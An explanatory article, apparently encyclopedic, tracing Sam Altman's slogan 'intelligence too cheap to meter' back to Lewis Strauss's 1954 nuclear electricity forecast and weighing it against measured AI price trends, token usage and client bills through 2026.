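# Sam Altman's slogan "intelligence too cheap to meter"

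## What Lewis Strauss predicted in 1954 and what "too cheap to meter" means

"Intelligence too cheap to meter" is a slogan that Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has used since 2024 to describe what he expects AI to become. The words "too cheap to meter" come from a prediction about electricity. On 16 September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told the National Association of Science Writers in New York that "our children" would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. The AEC made the country's nuclear weapons and ran its reactor research, so its chairman spoke with authority. The prediction failed, and the phrase became shorthand for technological promises that do not come true.

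### The speech

Strauss's prediction about electricity was one of several. He also expected the next generation to know of great regional famines only from history, to travel by sea and air at high speed with little danger, and to live far longer as disease gave way and people came to understand ageing. He called this "the forecast for an age of peace". Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reprints the passage in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*.

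Just before the forecast, Strauss listed what science had already done or was about to do, from transmuting elements to explaining photosynthesis, "all in 15 short years". That is roughly the time that had passed since the discovery of fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers a reactor. Some later versions of the quotation change the order of the sentences. Branko Terzic's *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* (2018), an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, puts the electricity first, which makes the fifteen years look like a deadline. In the NRC's text, Strauss gave no date for the cheap electricity beyond "our children".

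Strauss spoke at a hopeful moment for nuclear power. On 30 August, President Eisenhower had signed a law that opened the industry to private companies (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*). On 6 September, he had set off the groundbreaking for a full-scale plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. No commercial nuclear plant was running in the country yet, and Shippingport did not send power to the grid until December 1957.

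Strauss offered the forecast as a personal view, not as AEC policy. "A serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions," he told the science writers, but "as a person" he suffered from "no such inhibition". Later critics mostly ignored the distinction and quoted him as the voice of the agency and a new industry. Strauss himself did little to keep the distinction clear. Several days after the speech, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked him about the phrase and the prospects for "commercial power from atomic piles" (reactors). He answered that he expected his children and grandchildren to have electricity "too cheap to be metered", as he said water already was. He said the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it.

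### What the phrase literally claims

Metering a good such as water means measuring how much each customer uses and charging by the amount. This costs money because the supplier has to buy, maintain and read a meter for every home and work out a separate bill. A flat rate avoids most of that work because the charge does not depend on use. A good is too cheap to meter when measuring and billing its use costs more than the billing is worth, so the supplier does better to sell it at a flat rate or give it away. The good still costs something to produce, and somebody still pays for it.

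New York charged for water this way in 1954. According to Terzic, the city's utility treated the water itself as free and covered the cost of the system with a flat annual or quarterly charge, because meters would have added expense for no purpose. The charge depended on a building's size and its number of taps and fixtures. In the 1980s the city brought in meters to make people save water, so a good can stop being too cheap to meter if people waste too much of it under a flat rate.

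Terzic quotes experts who complained in 1917 that electricity meters cost so much to buy, read and maintain that "the unit cost of service to small consumers is prohibitive".

Metering also burdens customers in ways that don't show up in a utility's accounts. *Too Expensive to Meter* (Levinson and Odlyzko, 2008), a paper on charging for roads and communications, includes the time and mental effort people spend tracking their use. The slides for the paper repeat a story about AOL, an early internet provider that charged by the hour. One customer insisted that the hourly rate cheated her. Steve Case, who ran the company, looked up her account and found that she would pay more under a flat rate of $19.95 a month. She told him that she didn't care. A supplier may therefore stop metering a good that is not especially cheap, just because customers hate keeping track of their use.

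### The household bill

Whether electricity could ever have met the literal test depends on its marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more kilowatt-hour, and its fixed costs, such as the cost of a power plant, which stay the same however much electricity the plant supplies. Nuclear power has a very high fixed cost, but its supporters hoped its marginal cost would be very low because a reactor gets a great deal of heat from a little uranium.

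Terzic uses this to argue that Strauss "could have been right". He assumes that fuel and other variable costs made up 4 to 5 percent of the cost of generating nuclear power in 1957, and that generation made up about 40 percent of a household's bill, with the rest covering the wires and the utility's other costs. On a $100 bill, generation would be $40, of which $1.60 to $2 would vary with use. He also assumes that metering costs about 2 percent of the bill, or $2. In a system that ran entirely on nuclear power, the utility would therefore spend about as much on metering as on fuel and other variable costs.

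Suppose the utility now removes the meter and charges a flat rate. If the household uses as much electricity as before, its bill falls from $100 to about $98. If it doubles its use, the extra fuel costs another $1.60 to $2, and the bill returns to roughly $100. On these numbers, electricity could be too cheap to meter even though the household would still pay almost as much as before.

Terzic gives no source for his numbers, and his result is sensitive to the share of generating cost that is variable. With metering at $2 and generation at $40, variable costs equal the cost of metering at 5 percent of generating cost, the top of his range. At 20 percent they would come to $8, four times the cost of metering. Arjun Makhijani (2004), in *Atomic Myths, Radioactive Realities*, gives a reason to suspect a higher figure than Terzic's, because in the 1950s people thought uranium was scarce and expected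 fuel to be an important part of the cost of nuclear power. Makhijani heads an institute that opposes nuclear power, but he and Terzic largely agree on the size of the bill. He estimates that even nearly free fuel would have left 85 percent of the cost of electricity for homes and small businesses, and 60 percent for the largest industrial users.

A second weakness is that the calculation counts only fuel and assumes the existing power plants and wires are enough. That is true for one household that leaves the lights on, but if a whole city without meters switched to electric heating and turned it up on the same cold evening, the utility would have to build more plants and thicker lines. It is hard to know in advance how strongly people would react, but *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* reports that in another industry even tiny charges for use reduce use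 substantially, so removing them should increase it.

Economists who design electricity tariffs deal with this by splitting the bill. MIT CEEPR (2026), an energy policy centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends pricing energy at what it costs to supply at a given time and place, and recovering the costs of peak demand through a separate capacity charge. Households would pay a fixed charge for costs that do not vary with short-run use. If fuel were nearly free, the energy charge would shrink towards zero and the fixed charge would make up much of the bill, which is close to what Strauss described. But charging for capacity would still require measuring who uses power at the peak, and Terzic himself says he is not arguing against metering.

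### How people received it, and what nuclear power went on to cost

The people who sold electricity disliked the phrase from the start. Some said only that Strauss was too optimistic. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a utility in Ohio, called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill that there would still be a bill to pay. Terzic later based his defence on the same fact, which he takes to mean that meters could be removed. The trade journal *Electrical World* called the phrase a "delusion" that would make it harder for companies to explain their costs to customers, and said that utilities would meanwhile welcome many more homes with meters.

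The press received the phrase more warmly. William Laurence, a Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter at the *New York Times*, heard the speech and featured the phrase prominently in his articles and in a book. He expected that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel, could compete with it. Readers could easily mistake this forecast about fuel prices for one about electricity prices.

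Strauss's own agency had been much more cautious. In 1948 the AEC warned Congress against "unwarranted optimism" about nuclear power, and only months before the speech it told Congress only that reactors might eventually cost about as much as conventional plants. Holl and colleagues, who wrote their history for the US Department of Energy, found that none of the AEC's main reactor projects at the end of 1953 promised significant civilian power within the decade. Even Shippingport, the showpiece, had no chance of producing power at an economic cost. Industry was no more hopeful. C. G. Suits, the director of research at General Electric, said in a speech printed in 1951 that atomic energy was "expensive power, not cheap power". The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), Makhijani's organisation, reviewed technical studies from the 1940s and 1950s and found none that predicted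 cheap nuclear power in the near future, though some suggested that it might one day compete with coal.

Makhijani concludes from this record that the promise shaded into propaganda that the government knew to be false. The record shows that Strauss had no technical study to support his forecast, but not that he disbelieved it. He repeated it on the radio and added that he hoped to live to see it, which suggests he believed it. James Ramey, who later served as an AEC commissioner, remembered that "nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously".

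Nuclear power's costs turned out higher than the sceptics of 1954 had feared. In *The Nuclear Power Deception*, Makhijani and Saleska (1996) report that American utilities cancelled 121 reactors after 1974, at a loss of about $44.4 billion in 1990 dollars. By the mid-1990s, they write, new nuclear plants were the most expensive source of baseload (round-the-clock) power in common use in the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cheap dreams, expensive realities* reports that utilities abandoned half of the first generation of plants during construction and passed the cost overruns on the others to customers through higher rates.

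Both groups are critics of the industry, but AIER (2026), a free-market institute that objects mainly to the subsidies, gives a similar account. It reports that a 2005 law led to four new reactors. Their owners abandoned two during construction, and the other two started up in 2023 and 2024 after repeated delays and major overruns. In *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*, published in the trade journal Power Magazine, Kennedy Maize also writes that commercial nuclear electricity had real value but "never approached" being too cheap to meter.

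Most of this money went into building plants, which is a fixed cost. Strauss's forecast could have held if he had been moderately wrong about uranium, but not once reactors cost far more to build than anyone had planned, because customers pay for construction whether they are billed at a flat rate or by the meter.

### Fission or fusion

Defenders of the nuclear industry later proposed that Strauss was talking about fusion, the joining of light atoms, which powers the hydrogen bomb and which no one had yet used to generate electricity. On that reading, he never made the promise about fission reactors. Donald Hintz, the chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, said in 2003 that this "unfortunate quote" had plagued nuclear power since its early days and that it was about fusion.

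The Atomic Industrial Forum, an earlier industry group, made the case most fully in a 1980 article, relying on the opinions of Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. In 1954 the AEC was running a secret fusion power programme, Project Sherwood, which Strauss championed but could not mention in public. The passage names no source of power, which the Forum took to be deliberate. The Forum also argued that Strauss knew nuclear power would not be economical for years, and that he had his "children's, children's, children" in mind.

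The argument has some basis, since Strauss did care about fusion and the secrecy was real. But it depends on reading a meaning into what he left out, and Wellock, who checked Strauss's papers at the Herbert Hoover Presidential Library, found nothing to support it. He reports in the NRC history that the suggestions staff sent Strauss for the speech dealt with the civilian reactor programme of the day: the new Atomic Energy Act, Shippingport, declassification and medical isotopes. The speech discusses the discovery of fission and the economics of fission power, with no hint of a new source of energy.

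One of the memos to Strauss about the speech is now public. Allardice (1954), in *National Association of Science Writers Address*, suggested on 3 September that Strauss talk about radioactive fallout from very large bombs, and did not mention fusion power. This is weak evidence because the memo proposes only one topic, though it was secret, so Allardice had less reason to avoid mentioning fusion.

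The radio interview is harder to explain away, because the reporters asked about atomic piles, which are fission reactors, and Strauss answered their question. The phrase "close at hand" also fits badly with the Forum's account, which mentions great-grandchildren. Terzic, who wants to rehabilitate Strauss, accepts that he meant fission.

In August 1955, less than a year after the speech, Strauss was free to discuss fusion, and he revealed the AEC's programme and warned that there had been no breakthrough. He called fusion power a "very long range" prospect and asked his listeners to stress the word "very". Wellock concludes that Strauss was predicting a fission utopia in the foreseeable future, as the critics say, but was speaking only for himself.

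## What Altman has said and what he could mean

Altman described the goal before he borrowed Strauss's phrase for it. In a recorded interview that the software company Twilio played at a conference in Singapore in November 2023, he said that he wanted to bring the prices of both intelligence and energy "down to zero or close to zero", as Birmingham reported in *Sam Altman, the OpenAI CEO who was fired by his board* (2023). He had the high price of human intelligence in mind. Companies could not afford a dedicated employee for every customer, he said, but they could offer something like it if the price of intelligence fell by a factor of a million.

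### From hope to delivery

The earliest dated use of the slogan is from 7 May 2024, in a webinar at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The moderator asked about public investment in AI infrastructure. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), Altman answered that computing power for AI was probably the most important commodity of the future, and that the way to make it cheap was to "build lots of it". He hoped for so much of it that "we really finally get to talk about" intelligence too cheap to meter. The word "finally" suggests that he already knew the phrase, so he may well have used it earlier.

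On the *All-In* podcast the same month, he was less sure of the timing. He said, "I don't know, like, when we get to intelligence too cheap to meter," but he believed OpenAI could get there for "a pretty high level of intelligence", according to extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. At the time, OpenAI could not offer its best model, GPT-4, to free ChatGPT users because it was "very expensive" to run.

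A third version has no clear origin. The blogger Jonathan Stark, in *Too cheap to meter?* (23 May 2024), quoted Altman as saying, "We should all hope for a world where intelligence is too cheap to meter," but gave no source. The sentence resembles the Brookings remark, which also expressed a hope, and could be a tidied version of it.

Altman used the slogan in a product launch on 18 July 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small model. His post announcing it included the words "towards intelligence too cheap to meter" and a list of prices. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) gives them as 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write.) An answer of 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs, therefore cost only 0.03 cents, but OpenAI still metered it.

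Altman's claims grew stronger in 2025. In June, he wrote in his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". On 22 July, he told a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital that it "does in fact look like we're about to deliver on" the slogan. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports two reasons he gave. One was that OpenAI had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence more than tenfold a year for five years. The other was that AI had finished a coding task in five minutes, for "less than a dollar's worth of compute tokens", that would once have taken an expert days.

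In less than fifteen months, Altman went from hoping to talk about cheap intelligence to announcing that it was nearly here. His reasons also changed. At Brookings he argued for more construction and called the energy needed to power the chips a "super hard" bottleneck. At the Federal Reserve he pointed to prices that had already fallen.

Altman was still using the slogan in March 2026, when he also told a BlackRock infrastructure summit that people would buy intelligence "on a meter" (Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* covers both remarks). In October 2025 he described the same aim in other words to the economist Tyler Cowen, saying that OpenAI was investing in chips and energy to make superintelligence "super abundant and super cheap" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). At a town hall for people who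 build AI products, he predicted that by the end of 2026, $100 to $1,000 of inference (running a trained model) could produce software that used to take a team a year. Serious Insights' report on that event, *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*, uses the slogan in its title but does not quote him saying it.

By the summer of 2026 Altman was talking more about revenue and bills. On a podcast in July he said that OpenAI wanted to sell the best, most abundant and most cost-effective intelligence, and that modest profits on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training its models (recounted in Chinese by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). Revenue on that scale means that OpenAI plans to charge somebody, even if it charges very little for each answer.

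### The argument of "The Gentle Singularity"

In the essay, Altman comes closer than anywhere else to explaining why intelligence should become so cheap. He writes that intelligence and energy, or "ideas, and the ability to make ideas happen", have long been the main limits on human progress. He expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With enough of both, he says, people could in theory have anything else.

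He then describes several self-reinforcing processes. AI helps researchers find better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computer, which make AI better still. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. In the most extreme one, people might have to build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories. They would build more robots, which would build chip factories and data centres.

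He concludes from this that, as data centre production becomes automatic, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He said much the same at a Senate hearing a month earlier. *AI Doesn’t Need More Energy* (Luccioni, 2025) quotes him as saying that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy", and that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI.

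Altman leaves some of the reasoning unstated. The cost of an AI answer includes a share of the cost of the chips and the building, as well as the power. Chips and buildings are expensive largely because of the labour and machinery needed to make them. If machines did all of that work, and also made the machines, most of the cost would disappear and the cost of power would remain. But land near a good grid connection and some minerals would still be scarce, and the company that designs the best chip could still charge far more than the chip costs to make. An AI company could do the same with its answers, because low costs lead to low prices only if competition forces prices down. Altman expects that to happen. He told Cowen that profit margins would fall dramatically on most goods and services, and that companies like OpenAI would make more money at a lower margin.

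The timing is also hard to reconcile with what he said at the Federal Reserve. In the essay, robots that can do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027, and robots that build data centres would have to come later. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of a podcast interview with Altman, OpenAI was still only planning to use robots in building its data centres in October 2026. What OpenAI was "about to deliver" in July 2025 was therefore not the result of this process.

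Altman says abundance brings everything else only with "good governance". He proposes first solving the alignment problem, which he defines as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. He thinks the world should then concentrate on making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

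These are mostly conditions for cheap intelligence to do good, and they have little bearing on whether it becomes cheap. A badly aligned model can be cheap to run, and a near-monopoly can have very low costs. But concentration does affect the price, because a dominant seller would have less reason to pass on its savings.

### Three things the slogan could mean

Taken literally, the slogan means that nobody bills for the use of AI because billing would cost more than it brings in, as with New York's water in 1954. That test is harder to meet for AI than it was for water or electricity, because metering AI costs so little. The software that runs a model can count tokens as it processes them. Taking payments and handling disputes still costs something, but the price of AI would have to be tiny before counting tokens wasn't worth the money.

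Altman pointed out on *All-In* that many people used a free version of ChatGPT, on which OpenAI at the time ran no advertisements and did not try to make money. That shows OpenAI was willing to pay for its users' answers, not that the answers cost too little to bill. In the same interview he floated the idea of "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing power to use, resell or give away. People could resell their shares only if computing power was still scarce and somebody measured how much each person had.

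A supplier might also stop metering because customers dislike it, as AOL's did, but OpenAI's customers have preferred to keep it. Altman strongly dislikes charging by the token, and the original page for the October 2026 interview, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), labels one segment "Token pricing is fake". Huxiu reports that OpenAI had planned to drop token billing for its next model and charge one price for a whole task, but customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if padded output made that more expensive, because they could not see how OpenAI would set the price of a task. Charging by the task would also have been a kind of metering.

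A looser meaning is that AI becomes very cheap but companies still bill for it. This fits most of what Altman has said. He used the slogan to advertise a price list in 2024, and at the Federal Reserve his example was a job that cost less than a dollar in tokens. On *All-In*, he promised only "a pretty high level" of intelligence, which also fits. A company could make last year's abilities almost free and still charge a lot for its newest model. Altman seems to expect something like that. He told Cowen that he wanted the smartest model to discover new science, and that OpenAI would find a way to make money from discoveries no other model could make.

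The essay and the Senate testimony point to a price close to the cost of the electricity an answer consumes. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not end metered billing. Utilities meter electricity because it costs money to generate and customers use very different amounts. If energy limits the supply of AI, as Altman told the Senate, then each answer uses energy that could have served other customers, which gives the supplier a good reason to keep metering.

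### What the electricity for a query costs

Altman writes in the essay that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 0.0034 cents, so one dollar pays for about 29,000 queries. Someone who asked 30 questions a day would use about 37 cents of electricity in a year, too little for any company to bother billing.

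The calculation leaves out the cost of chips, buildings, staff and research, including training the model. Altman also does not explain how he arrived at 0.34 watt-hours or which models the average covers. In 2024, a 500-token answer from GPT-4o mini was priced at 0.03 cents, about nine times the cost of the electricity for Altman's average query. The comparison is rough, because the price is for one small model and the energy figure is an average from a year later.

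An average query in 2025 was also a small task. AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, read and write far more text. In June 2026 Altman said that the heaviest user inside OpenAI was using about 100 billion tokens a month (Axios, *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*, 2026). The worldwide average was about 100,000 tokens per person, according to the Miami Herald, so the heaviest user consumed a million times as much. The table shows how this affects a monthly bill. The electricity figures are based on the assumptions that Altman's average query involves 1,000 tokens and that every token takes the same energy.

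| | Average person (100,000 tokens a month) | OpenAI's heaviest user (100 billion tokens a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity alone, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.34 cents | $3,400 |
| GPT-4o mini's 2024 prices | 1.5 to 6 cents | $15,000 to $60,000 |

The estimate in the electricity row could easily be several times too high or too low. Larger models need more energy per token, while agents reread a lot of text that a system can store and reuse with little energy. But an error of that size would not close a millionfold gap. Even if AI cost no more than its electricity, a supplier could ignore the average person's use but would still want to bill the heaviest user. Clients had already begun to notice such bills. At the same event, Altman repeated what he called a meme among them, that a company had spent its entire 2026 budget in the first quarter (Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits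 AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*).

A single task can cost far more than that. Huxiu reports that OpenAI spent about $10 million of computing power on one proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This was an experiment to find the limits of many agents working together, and few customers will ever order anything like it. But Altman expects the number of tokens people use to rise another millionfold. If the average person's use grew that much and each token took as much energy as in the table, the electricity alone would cost each person $3,400 a month.

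## Whether AI is getting cheaper

Altman's case for the slogan depends on his claim, in the essay *Three Observations* (February 2025), that the price of any given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". He contrasts this with Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6 times a year. In a podcast interview with *The Times* that month, he said the price of a level of intelligence falls tenfold a year "once it's achieved", according to the newsletter The AI Corner, so the claim covers only abilities that some model already has.

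### How to measure it

Researchers test the claim by tracking the price at fixed capability, which is the cost of a set level of AI performance, whichever model supplies it. They choose a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and a score on it. They then find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date and measure how fast the lowest price falls.

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI tracked how the price of reaching a given score changed on six benchmarks. Developers pay more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so Epoch averaged the two prices, counting three input tokens for every output token. In November 2022, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 64.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and cost $20 per million tokens. Four months later GPT-3.5 Turbo did at least as well for $2. By October 2024 a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, beat that score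 for 7 cents, so the price had fallen nearly 300-fold in under two years.

### Altman's GPT-4 example

Altman illustrates his claim by saying that the price per token fell about 150-fold "from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024". The launch prices do not support this figure. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives the same prices. The averages in the table use Epoch AI's weighting.

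| Model | Launch | Input | Output | Average | Fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7.50 | 5 times |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 | 143 times |

Altman probably meant GPT-4o mini. The mix-up matters because a lower price supports his claim only if the cheaper model is as good as GPT-4, and GPT-4o mini was a small model. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 48 percent on hard maths problems, against 23 percent for GPT-4, and human judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's. But it scored below GPT-4's 86 percent on MMLU. The cheapest model in the data to match that MMLU score in mid-2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19, or one-seventeenth of GPT-4's price. In February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched it for 18 cents, about 1/200 of GPT-4's price.

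That last price drop took 23 months, a rate of about 17-fold a year. The drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the pair Altman named, was only about fourfold a year. His example is wrong as he wrote it, but the price of matching GPT-4's score dropped faster than he claimed, even on the benchmark where GPT-4o mini fell short.

### What independent researchers found

Across all its benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Altman's tenfold figure is near the bottom of that range. The fastest falls all began after January 2024, and Epoch cautioned that they might not last. Some of its trends are based on as few as four models. According to Silicon Canals, Stanford's AI Index gives the same 9-to-900-fold range, so it is probably repeating Epoch's result.

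Epoch left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and so can be expensive per answer even when they are cheap per token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included them by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the number of tokens used times the price per token. Its prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The table gives its main results.

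| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost at a fixed score | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result is very uncertain. It comes from 13 data points, and its interval includes values below 1, which would mean costs rose.

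These figures also apply only to a buyer who always picks the best value, because Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. When they included all models, the annual falls shrank to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6 times. Companies that choose a model for its speed, or because they already use the supplier, probably saw falls closer to these slower rates.

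The rate also depends on the level of ability. The cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This fits poorly with the slogan, because the abilities closest to being too cheap to meter are falling in price most slowly. At 1.7-fold a year, a tenfold fall takes more than four years. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that prices for older levels of performance fell faster after January 2024 than before. The two studies cover different periods, and the slowdown may be recent.

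*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much slower falls. Token prices dropped about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years (a 1.9-fold fall per year) and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years (1.6-fold). The mid-tier rate is no faster than Moore's law as Altman states it. Du tracks token prices within each tier, where the models keep improving, so these rates leave out the gain in quality. They are a better guide to what customers pay per token if they keep upgrading within a tier.

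The price of a fixed AI ability fell roughly tenfold a year between 2023 and 2025, although the best estimate for science questions is about half that rate. In March 2026, Altman claimed a faster drop. According to TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, he said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen 1,000-fold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4. The two models came out about a year and a half apart, so that would be about a hundredfold a year, three times the fastest rate Gundlach and colleagues found.

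### Whether suppliers are selling at a loss

Prices can fall because AI costs less to run or because suppliers accept lower profits, or even losses, to win customers. Suppliers can't sustain losses indefinitely, so whether prices keep falling depends partly on why they fell.

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. The cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year among these models and 5.3-fold among all models. They attribute the difference, a factor of about 1.15, to competition on price. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in the fall among open-weight models, and they attribute the remaining factor of 3.2 to better algorithms.

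On this evidence, most of the fall in prices comes from lower costs. Competition mattered more in maths, where the same calculation gives a factor of 2.5. Price cuts from competition cannot continue indefinitely, because a supplier has only so much profit to give up. In November 2024, the investment firm a16z listed thinner profit margins among the reasons for falling prices, and expected the fall to continue, but perhaps more slowly.

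Suppliers can also make answers cheaper by spending more on training. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation), or train it for much longer than usual (overtraining). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training computation makes each answer about ten times cheaper to compute. This lowers the marginal cost but raises the fixed cost, as with a nuclear plant, so the supplier benefits only if it sells enough answers to cover the fixed cost. The same paper warns that the threefold estimate for algorithms comes from two benchmarks and a small number of open models over a short period.

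Prices may cover the cost of running a model without covering the cost of creating it. Outsiders can hardly check this for the newest models. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla (2026) had to estimate revenue and costs for OpenAI's GPT-5 from reported details, leaks and remarks by Altman. Altman's answer is that modest profits on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training, which implies that OpenAI needs far more sales.

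### How bills rise while prices fall

A customer's spending on AI is the product of three numbers:

spending = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Altman's claim concerns only the price per token. Spending also depends on the number of tasks and the tokens used for each, and these can grow faster than the price falls. Suppose a chatbot answers a question with 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 2 cents. A year later the price has fallen to $1 per million, but the company now uses an agent that reads files and checks its own work, and each task takes 60,000 tokens. A task now costs 6 cents, three times as much as before. If the company also gives the agent five times as many tasks, its spending rises fifteenfold.

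Altman expected some of this. In *Three Observations*, he adds to the tenfold claim that "lower prices lead to much more use". In the extreme case, which economists call the Jevons paradox, people use more of a resource in total after it becomes cheaper to use. Spending also rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

Another of Altman's observations explains why tokens per task keep growing. He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If that factor is ten and prices fall tenfold a year, a customer can move up one step a year without spending more, but moving up two steps in a year costs ten times as much.

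Customers who use the best models have paid more over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress over time coincided with higher spending on each run of the test.

The list prices of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, have not followed the tenfold rule either. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), 20 percent less than the model it replaced. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later at the same price (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026, a listing on a price-comparison site). Both cost $16 per million tokens with Epoch AI's weighting,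 about twice the price of GPT-4o in May 2024 and about half that of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's top model in March 2024. If the best model's price had fallen tenfold a year from GPT-4o's, it would now be about 2 cents per million tokens.

A customer who moves to the newest model may therefore pay more per token. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) advised readers to keep Sol for work it already did reliably and pay for Astra only on difficult jobs. Customers who follow that advice benefit from falling prices at fixed capability instead of always paying for a better model.

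The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the list price, and a new model may need fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which would cut the cost per task by more than the cut in price. Competition is also pushing prices down. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes the November releases as part of a price war, though the cuts so far have been only a fifth.

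### Clients' bills in 2026

By mid-2026, AI bills had become a problem for OpenAI's clients. Altman said in June that cost "never came up" at the beginning of the year but was now "all of a sudden, a huge issue", according to Tom's Hardware. He ranked it second among clients' concerns, behind simplifying their work with AI, Axios reports.

He also said that OpenAI's heaviest user went through 100,000 tokens a month about six and a half years earlier, and that the figure is now 100 billion. That is a millionfold rise, or a little over eightfold a year. If prices had fallen tenfold a year, they would have dropped about three-million-fold, and the heaviest user's bill would have shrunk to about a third of what it was. With the 600-fold fall in token prices that Du measured over roughly the same period, the bill would have grown about 1,700-fold. The tenfold rule applies to someone who still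 wants what a 2020 model could do, which is surely not the case for OpenAI's heaviest user.

Tom's Hardware reported that the team of Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, spent $1.3 million in a month on 603 billion OpenAI tokens, which works out to $2.16 per million. That is far below list prices for frontier models, probably because agents mostly reread stored text, for which OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal input price on models such as GPT-6 Astra. At Steinberger's rate, OpenAI's heaviest user would pay about $216,000 a month, while the average person's 100,000 tokens would cost 22 cents.

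Some of this spending was waste. Amazon employees admitted giving agents unnecessary tasks to keep their places on an internal leaderboard of AI use, and Microsoft reportedly cut back its licences for Anthropic's coding tool because of the cost. Companies can save money by cutting such waste. But Altman expects that AI will next run constantly, without waiting for a prompt, which would increase the number of tasks again.

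### The Navier–Stokes proof

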